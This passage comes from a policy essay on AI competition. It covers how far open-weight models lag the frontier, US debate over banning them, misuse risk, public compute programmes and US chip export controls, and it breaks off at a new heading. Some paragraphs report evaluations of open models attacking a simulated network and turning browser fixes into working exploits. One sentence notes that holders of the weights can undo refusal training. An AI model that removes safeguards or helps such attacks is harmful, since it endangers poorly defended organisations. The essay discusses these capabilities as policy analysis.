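Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters separately because of the risk of misuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months in October.

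| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five subject areas | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 |
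| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR's time horizons | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 |

The gap shows no steady trend, narrowing when a strong open model comes out and widening with the next closed one. K3 had brought it down to about five points by September. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174. An open model still at September's level would then have been about 16 points behind, twice the average gap of early 2026.

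The measurements also cover only the past. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' level. Only the first can be measured, but a leader's power depends on the second. If AI research is speeding up for the leaders alone, the measured lag could stay steady even though the follower will never catch up.

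### The American ban that didn't happen

The US government supported open models in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release, but it called for easier access to compute for start-ups and academics, and for wider use of open models by small businesses. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and some of the figures above come from those evaluations.

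This support weakened when the best open models were Chinese. After K3 appeared, officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a source as saying that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

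After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration dropped the idea and turned to making American models more competitive. It also left open models out of its voluntary arrangement for testing advanced AI, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One lobbyist told Axios that the arrangement was never the right tool for Chinese models because it relies on the developers' cooperation.

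A ban would have been hard to justify as a safety measure, because it would have stopped law-abiding American companies from using K3 while criminals and foreign governments could still have downloaded it. It would have been worse as a parity measure, because those companies would have lost one of their main alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who signed the letter and why Anthropic didn't

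On 24 July 2026, about 25 companies published a letter against restrictions on open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Many more have since signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and Amazon, and Willison (2026) counted 235 companies by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI did not sign at first but did so within days, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just reported that it shared Anthropic's position.

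The signers admit that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that closed models can be breached too, that openness lets more people find flaws, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They ask the government to pay attention to things a release doesn't include, such as compute for start-ups and shared datasets. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

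The signers also have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open models. The same applies to Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

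Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his refusal in a post Anthropic published that month. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

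Amodei feared, for example, that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to make and distribute even in the best case. He wanted the government to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He also wanted it to stop industrial-scale distillation and to keep powerful chips from China.

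The test would apply equally to all developers, but it would probably affect open ones more. A closed developer that fails can add monitoring or restrict who uses the model, and try again. An open developer has fewer remedies, so a strict test could amount to a ban on its strongest models. Amodei thinks better methods may make open models safer and says the tests should settle the matter.

### Misuse and the months of warning

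A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to the copies once the weights are public. UK AISI adds that people with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

Current open models are released with weak safeguards. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting to hack when CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly tested it. The agencies had K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to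 small, poorly protected organisations. The agencies published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

An open model can do serious harm even if it is months behind the best models. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who update software at human speed are exposed to any attacker with such a model.

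Some evidence suggests that openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The risk specialist Henry Papadatos replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Smith and colleagues also report research suggesting that many harms come from how capable and available a model is, whether or not its weights are public. On that view, a fair measure of an open release's risk is how much it adds to what criminals can already do with closed models.

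Anthropic shares more narrowly. Through its Project Glasswing, The Next Web reports, vetted organisations can use its best hacking models early to find and fix flaws in their own software, but Anthropic keeps the weights. These organisations are like the qualified recipients in Google's search case, except that Anthropic chooses them. The project gives defenders a head start, but everyone depends on Anthropic's judgement of who counts as a defender.

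The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a head start, which UK AISI describes as time to prepare before criminals can get today's best capabilities without safeguards. People who want parity among developers would like to shorten this lag. With a lag of four to seven months, the outcome depends on whether hospitals, banks and software makers can protect themselves in that time. Fixing an urgent software flaw that quickly seems plausible, but producing a new vaccine seems very doubtful.

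### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg gives the fullest argument for wide distribution in Meta's 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He says safety comes from people and institutions with competing interests checking each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unjustly, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where one person with a superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the world's software would be repaired.

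Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, worried less about military power than about a few companies deciding what billions of people read. Georgetown University's CSET quotes his view that the proprietary AI systems that will soon mediate everyone's "digital diet" are more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from open models.

Zuckerberg's examples work because a lawyer can answer another lawyer and a programmer can fix a flaw, but having the same AI as an attacker doesn't make anyone immune to an engineered virus. He says that bad actors have had access to harmful compounds for decades and that these have rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there's little money in using them. That is a fair point about the past, but those people had to do the difficult work without an expert AI.

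He also wants the police, the military and other defenders always to have more power than bad actors, through more compute and sometimes better models. He proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained models to review. This would help secure important systems, but it would also give the government the strongest AI first. Citizens' open models would then be a check on companies far more than on the state.

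Differences in computing power also limit the argument. Two owners of K3 don't have equal power if one can run a thousand copies and the other can run one. Open weights give everyone the same model, which matters a great deal when the alternative is no model or one that a company can withdraw, but they don't change the differences in hardware.

### What openness costs the leaders

CSET lists lower revenue for developers among the risks of open models, since customers who can use a free model may stop paying for a closed one. UK AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In August 2026 an open model ranked first for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Eight of its ten most used models that month had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven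 of those eight.

Ho notes that OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market because most people who use Claude don't go through it. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year, so open models don't seem to have ruined the leading companies. A likely reason, given in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, is that open models make a task cheap once they can do it, but by then the best closed models are doing more valuable tasks.

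Open competition may therefore reduce what a developer earns from a lead of a few months without taking away the profit from staying ahead. In the race models, a smaller prize for a narrow lead gives developers less reason to cut corners. But the leader earns most of its money in the months before the open models arrive, which could make it hurry to the next release.

### Who decides whether the next model is open

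Nearly all followers depend on a few companies that choose to publish their weights, and those companies change their minds. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first strong model after Llama, without publishing the weights. It has said it will eventually offer open versions, and it signed the July letter. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI agent with a free version, but Meta could withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers. Alibaba has also shown signs of keeping more of its best models closed.

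A company that is behind has good reasons to release its weights, because doing so wins users, attracts researchers and deprives the leader of some income. These reasons weaken as the company catches up and has something worth selling. Smith and colleagues warn that large firms can also use selective openness to entrench themselves, by getting outsiders to build on their technology while they keep control of everything else. If a closed company finally pulls ahead, earlier open weights will remain available but may be of little use against it.

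China's government could also restrict open models, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. These terms are generous to open developers, but an unreleased model isn't public, so Beijing could apparently still refuse a licence for it.

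## Public computing for developers who cannot buy it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running many copies takes a data centre, and experimenting towards a successor takes a much larger one. Several governments now pay for computing power that researchers, start-ups and smaller countries can't afford. OpenAI is a good comparison for these programmes because its compute is easier to estimate than its rivals', as it has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

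### American programmes for researchers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot provides computing time, data and tools to American researchers, teachers, students, start-ups and small businesses. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, which supply much of this.

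CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that the initial resources equalled about 5,000 H100 chips. That figure combines some 29,000 graphics chips, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised AI systems, and assumes they all run at full capacity. OpenAI had about 21 times as much compute when the pilot opened. By the end of 2025 it had about 350 times the pilot's initial total, though NAIRR has gained contributors since it opened, so the real ratio is probably lower. One new contributor, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips, according to NSF. That equals 114 chips running for a year, or about 34 minutes of computing on OpenAI's fleet.

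By September 2026 the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 800 projects, and NSF was setting up what looked like a permanent operations centre in San Diego. But Congress still hasn't given NAIRR permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In August, NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. The money pays for coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and donors are supposed to supply most of the machines.

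CalCompute, California's version, is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, set up a group to design a public cluster, with its plan due by January 2027. Marketplace, a business radio programme, reported that start-ups and non-profit researchers would use it. CalCompute started with no chips, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million, because the law provided none and made even the planning depend on later funding.

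### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has the most ambitious programme. Its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, oversees 19 "AI factories," which give small firms and start-ups free help using its supercomputers. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories," which companies would build in two phases. The table uses the minimum sizes in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) and compares all entries with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

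| Programme | H100-equivalents | OpenAI had this many times as much | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, initial resources | 5,000 | 349 | Running |
| JUPITER in Germany, the EU's most powerful AI factory | 24,000 | 73 | Running |
| One medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 70 | Bids due 4 February 2027 |
| The same site, second phase | 75,000 | 23 | Not funded |
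| One large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 44 | Bids due 30 December 2026 |
| The same site, second phase | 100,000 | 17 | Not funded |
| All seven, first phase | 220,000 | 8 | Not built |
| All seven, second phase | 600,000 | 3 | Not built |

The last rows are too favorable because they compare sites that may open in 2028 with OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple in 2026, which would take it to about 7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, it would have at least 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, even with chips no more efficient than its 2025 fleet. The first phase of all seven gigafactories combined would then equal a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute.

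The money is also small compared with what the leading developers spend. The European Commission hopes for €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the whole public contribution would pay for about eleven weeks of that. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), plus whatever the member states put up to match it. The rest depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that nobody has agreed yet.

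European developers will not get all of the compute either. The consortia will own the sites, and the public authorities will only buy time on them. The EU caps its contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. If the two contributions covered a third of that cost and bought a third of the capacity, public users would share about 200,000 H100-equivalents once all seven sites were finished. The consortia can rent out the rest commercially, including to American cloud companies, which needn't meet all the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. When the public buyers require it, a consortium must make its best effort to provide a single undivided block of chips for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model, which could help a would-be rival to OpenAI.

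The programme is running late. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced it in February 2025. The call for bids opened more than half a year behind schedule, with planned public support cut from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*. The first deadline, 12 November 2026, moved to 3 December after no bids arrived, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. EuroHPC then gave medium sites until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures. In late November it extended the deadline for large sites again. Winners will probably sign contracts in 2027 and then have up to 18 months to start operating.

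Several consortia plan to bid. Telefónica leads one with the Spanish government and the bank Santander, and Telia and Nokia have formed another across the Nordic and Baltic countries. But TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics, and Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* relays a newspaper report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left a German bid. Participants quoted in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* worry most about demand, because very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. If they are right, weak demand as well as a shortage of chips is keeping Europe from the frontier.

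### What public computers have produced

BigScience, a volunteer project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained the large language model BLOOM on a public supercomputer. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries. The French government subsidised their time on the machine, Jean Zay, near Paris, where they trained the model on 384 Nvidia chips for about three and a half months.

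BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages. It appeared in July 2022, two years after GPT-3. In a Stanford comparison of thirty models that autumn, BLOOM scored below the original GPT-3 on accuracy and far below OpenAI's newer version. But the project gave outsiders a model of that size whose internals they could study, along with the data and software used to build it.

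Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre on the publicly owned Alps machine, and published its weights, code and training data in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Apertus came out less than a month after GPT-5, but the team compared its performance with that of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024.

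That gap is mainly due to factors other than a shortage of chips for the training run. The developers trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than Epoch's figure for DeepSeek R1 and about the same as its figure for Kimi K2.5, and both of those models were far closer to the frontier. The Swiss team had public computing power for the run, but it had less experience, did not train Apertus to reason at length as R1 does, and left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training. Commercial developers could also draw on more experiments and, apparently in some cases, distillation.

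### The Oxford blueprint

On a larger scale, countries could pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers," countries with many researchers and substantial data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. An AI governance group at Oxford published the paper, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The paper leaves the membership open, but most of the computers it mentions are in the EU.

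Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without leading AI models of their own must either rely on American or Chinese suppliers, who can cut off access or dictate terms, or let their economies and armed forces fall behind. They don't trust open models to solve this, because they expect governments to block the release of the most capable ones. Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 make that more plausible.

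The partnership would pool three things:

| Resource | What members would contribute | What the memo counts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Public supercomputers and gigafactories, linked across borders where possible | 24,000 chips at JUPITER, a new French supercomputer, and five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027 |
| Talent | Researchers working at a few core sites, some of them returning from abroad | 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China |
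| Data | Specialised national and industrial datasets, and shared spending on expert labelling | No total |

Members would share the resulting models through licences, perhaps in proportion to what each had paid in. Appointed managers would run the project day to day so that governments wouldn't have to agree on every decision. The memo cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It also mentions ITER, the international fusion reactor, which is less encouraging because its members signed the agreement in 2006 and don't expect it to begin research operations until 2034.

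### Whether it could reach the frontier in 2026

The blueprint's compute figures quickly became outdated. Its chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone two months later is larger than the chart's total for the United States. The chart evidently misses most of the world's chips, so at best it gives a rough idea of proportions. The plan for five gigafactories by 2027 is now for up to seven. None has been started, and their first phases would be a quarter to two fifths of the promised size.

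Even so, JUPITER could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in a little over a week. This estimate assumes that an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers normally use for training, and that a well-run job achieves perhaps a third of that. When K2.5 was released, it was six points behind the best closed model on Epoch's index. Europe therefore already has a computer big enough to train a model not far behind the frontier, if it has people with the skills to do so.

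Staying at a comparable level is much harder than reaching it because of the experiments developers run between one model and the next. The half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and development would have been roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If all seven gigafactories were complete and used for nothing else, they would supply about 70% of that, some years later.

The blueprint's cost projections have the same problem. It projects that in 2026 the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion. According to a note in the memo, these are prices for one run and one cluster, whereas OpenAI's $50 billion is a year's spending on compute. If research again takes half of that, OpenAI's research compute alone would cost more than four times as much as the cluster.

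Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership would probably need much more investment to keep up. They propose betting on better methods instead of scale, and they point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got close to the frontier for less. But CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. The memo calls this position fast-following and rejects it as costly and insecure. A partnership on the planned budget would most likely become a fast follower itself, though its members would control it.

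The talent count is weaker evidence than it appears. It includes everyone born outside the United States and China, even those who have worked in California for decades, and it does not estimate how many would move. Citations also favour senior academics, who may not know how to train current models. Meta's pay packages have not brought it to the frontier.

No government has taken up the full plan. The closest effort so far is an initiative of eight European companies that the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced on 3 December 2026. As part of it, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, will develop European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

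### Ageing chips, American suppliers and one more racer

A public programme that buys a fixed amount of compute falls behind while officials are still evaluating bids. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have had about a quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, just before von der Leyen's announcement. A year later it would have had a seventeenth, and by the end of 2026 it would probably have a seventieth. EuroHPC scores bids higher for using the newest chips, and the second phase lets builders buy a later generation. These rules keep the equipment modern but don't raise the minimum size.

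Governments could avoid both the delay of building and the ageing of hardware by renting computing power. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist who builds open models at the University of Washington and the institute Ai2, told Marketplace that the United States should build new public infrastructure and probably also subsidise commercial providers. But a government that rents has to bid against the leading AI developers. According to Epoch AI, their demand has helped push up the hourly price of renting a graphics chip by about 30% in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues would accept renting at first but move away from it later, because a foreign owner could end the partnership.

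Owning the building doesn't remove that dependence, because the chips will still come from America, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, and the blueprint assumes that the United States will keep selling them. An American government that wanted to stop a European rival could refuse to sell them.

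Public computing could also make the race more dangerous by adding a competitor. A public project a year behind should do little harm if only the runner-up can threaten the leader, as in the 2013 model when capabilities are public. In some later models, the number of competitors matters too. The danger grows as the project catches up.

The blueprint answers that a public partnership would behave differently because it wouldn't owe shareholders a quick profit and could concentrate on reliable systems. It adds that a responsible project would attract researchers who dislike working for secretive companies, which might push those companies to improve. This is plausible for a project that governments set up for safety. But the blueprint also promises members stronger armed forces and warns that a "critical window of opportunity is closing." Governments that joined for those reasons would be under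 much the same pressure to hurry as everyone else.

### Compute for research and oversight

Public compute can also support research on AI models, which takes far less of it. The amount needed depends on the size of the models being studied, not on how much compute the leading developer owns. Each copy of Kimi K3 takes 18 H100s, so a pool of 5,000 could hold over 250 copies. According to Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, even a well-equipped university usually has only a few hundred advanced chips. That is still enough to run experiments on one of the strongest open models.

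Some research requires training a model from scratch. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this to study how to keep a model from giving instructions for biological weapons, because no leading company lets outsiders examine and alter the inside of its models for such experiments. Its director, Stella Biderman, compares AI companies with tobacco companies that knew about lung cancer, because AI companies may also know of dangers that they have no commercial reason to publish. She wants research that doesn't depend on their money or permission. Volunteers and donated cloud time supported some of this work, and a modest public programme could support much more.

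NSF is aiming at roughly this level. Ellen Zegura, then acting head of its computer science directorate, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that NSF would be "priced out" of the highest end and should give many researchers access to the level below. She added that they must stay "in shooting distance," because otherwise an idea that works on a small machine has no path to a large one. OpenAI has 350 times the computing power the pilot started with, so researchers will already be unable to try many ideas about training, though they can still test and study finished models.

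Research of this kind barely narrows the gap in capability, since the leaders can read the published results too, but it doesn't add another competitor either. It lets people outside the companies check the companies' claims. For closed models, though, the main obstacle is access rather than chips. Even with 10,000 chips, a university or regulator couldn't examine a model that a developer keeps in-house unless the developer agreed or the law required it.

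## Limits on computing power between the United States and China

European developers can buy American chips, but Chinese developers mostly can't, because since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale to China of its best AI chips and the machines that make them. This policy is meant to keep a gap in computing power open. The two countries could instead agree on caps that closed the gap or froze it, as the great naval powers did with battleships in 1922.

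### American export controls since 2022

US controls on chip exports to China have changed often. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100. The US government banned its sale to China in October 2023, but by then DeepSeek had bought the H800s on which it later trained R1. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that selling China three million H200s in a year would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

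The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Close allies such as Britain and Japan would have had no cap, and China would have remained barred. The rule would have capped imports for roughly 150 other countries (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). The basic cap was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, although approved companies could get more. OpenAI alone had 35 times that much by the end of 2025. The rule aimed to stop China from getting chips through third countries, but it would also have kept countries such as Switzerland and Poland far from the frontier.

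The rule never took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the replacement rule.

The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. Earlier controls applied to the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could legally use banned chips in a data centre abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.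 If a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

The threshold is low for training. At a third of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need about nine months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. But the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent a few hundred chips in each of many separate places. Spreading chips out this way would hinder one large training run much more than small experiments or answering customers' queries. The government will also judge licence applications case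 by case, so it could loosen the rule in practice without changing its text.

### What the controls did to the gap

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of around 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI had. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

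Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

The large American lead in compute has produced a fairly small lead in capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It also cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and the institute calculates that this should put China 13 months behind, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation reduces that lag by about half.

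The controls explain only part of the 16-fold difference in compute, because American companies also spend more. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones did. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so the 60% higher price sets China back by roughly two months. The true effect is probably larger, since Chinese companies might have spent much more if Nvidia had been free to sell to them.

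RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the effect of chip controls is hard to see in model releases because the controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run. A laboratory can gather enough chips to train one good model and still lack the chips to run many experiments and serve many customers.

*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual survey found China's models had almost caught up with America's in performance. A month later, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was eight months behind. CAISI's estimate is the better guide, because developers couldn't train for all of its tests.

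### The case for an American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues at length for keeping the gap between American and Chinese AI open. It claims that the United States may lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops the distillation of American models. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling at the rate METR currently estimates, American models would then handle tasks 10 to 100 times as long as Chinese models could.

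Anthropic worries most about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best AI. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and AI could remove that limit. New military abilities could reach the field within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared through Project Glasswing in April 2026, could find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the party could have used it against American infrastructure.

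Anthropic also argues that safety will suffer if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, because companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. It supports talks with China on safety but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

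This applies the 2013 race model to countries, but Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, and a longer American lead over China does not widen the gap between those two companies. The longer lead would help only if governments used it to make all American developers slow down.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that a bigger lead would make the United States comfortable slowing its own AI progress. Several people in Washington told her the country needed one first, but when she asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?" nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the required lead depends more on anxiety about China than on benchmarks, so getting ahead first can become a permanent reason not to regulate. Anthropic does give a number for the lead, but it also says the competition has no finish line, and it doesn't say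 at what point the United States should use its lead to be more cautious.

Qian's reply is the best one to the safety argument, but it doesn't address the argument about repression and war. The problem with that argument is that an American lead only delays China's getting the same abilities. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets the abilities of 2028's American models in 2029 or 2030. A delay is valuable if defenders use it well, as is also true of open models and hacking.

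Seeking a lead can also make rivals more hostile, which in the race model cancels some of the benefit. When Amodei called again for chip restrictions in September, China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering" and the state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### The naval ratios of 1922

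After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at a pace they could barely afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited their battle fleets to 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 tons respectively, a ratio of 5:5:3, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the signatories stopped building battleships for ten years.

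Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure, which its admirals considered the minimum for beating a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. It settled for 60%, and in return the Americans and British agreed not to add fortifications to most of their western Pacific bases. American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Japan would give way.

The limits held well for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch and were nearly impossible to hide. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty allowed in unlimited numbers if each was 10,000 tons or less. All the signatories built cruisers up to that limit, and some Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. Many Japanese officers thought their government had accepted too little,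 and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice the old maximum size.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the major navies for about fourteen years, and Japan withdrew openly and slowly enough for the others to respond. But the treaty capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers and not the quality of their aircraft, which improved so much that carriers replaced battleships as the main weapon at sea. Two navies with equal carrier tonnage could be far from equal in strength if one had better aircraft and pilots.

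An AI treaty would face a harder dispute over ratios than the interwar naval treaties did. Freezing computing power at its present distribution would give China about one chip for every seven American ones, whereas Japan left the naval treaties over a ratio of three to five. Equal shares would require the United States to give up most of its advantage or help China build more computing power.

### Chips that report on themselves

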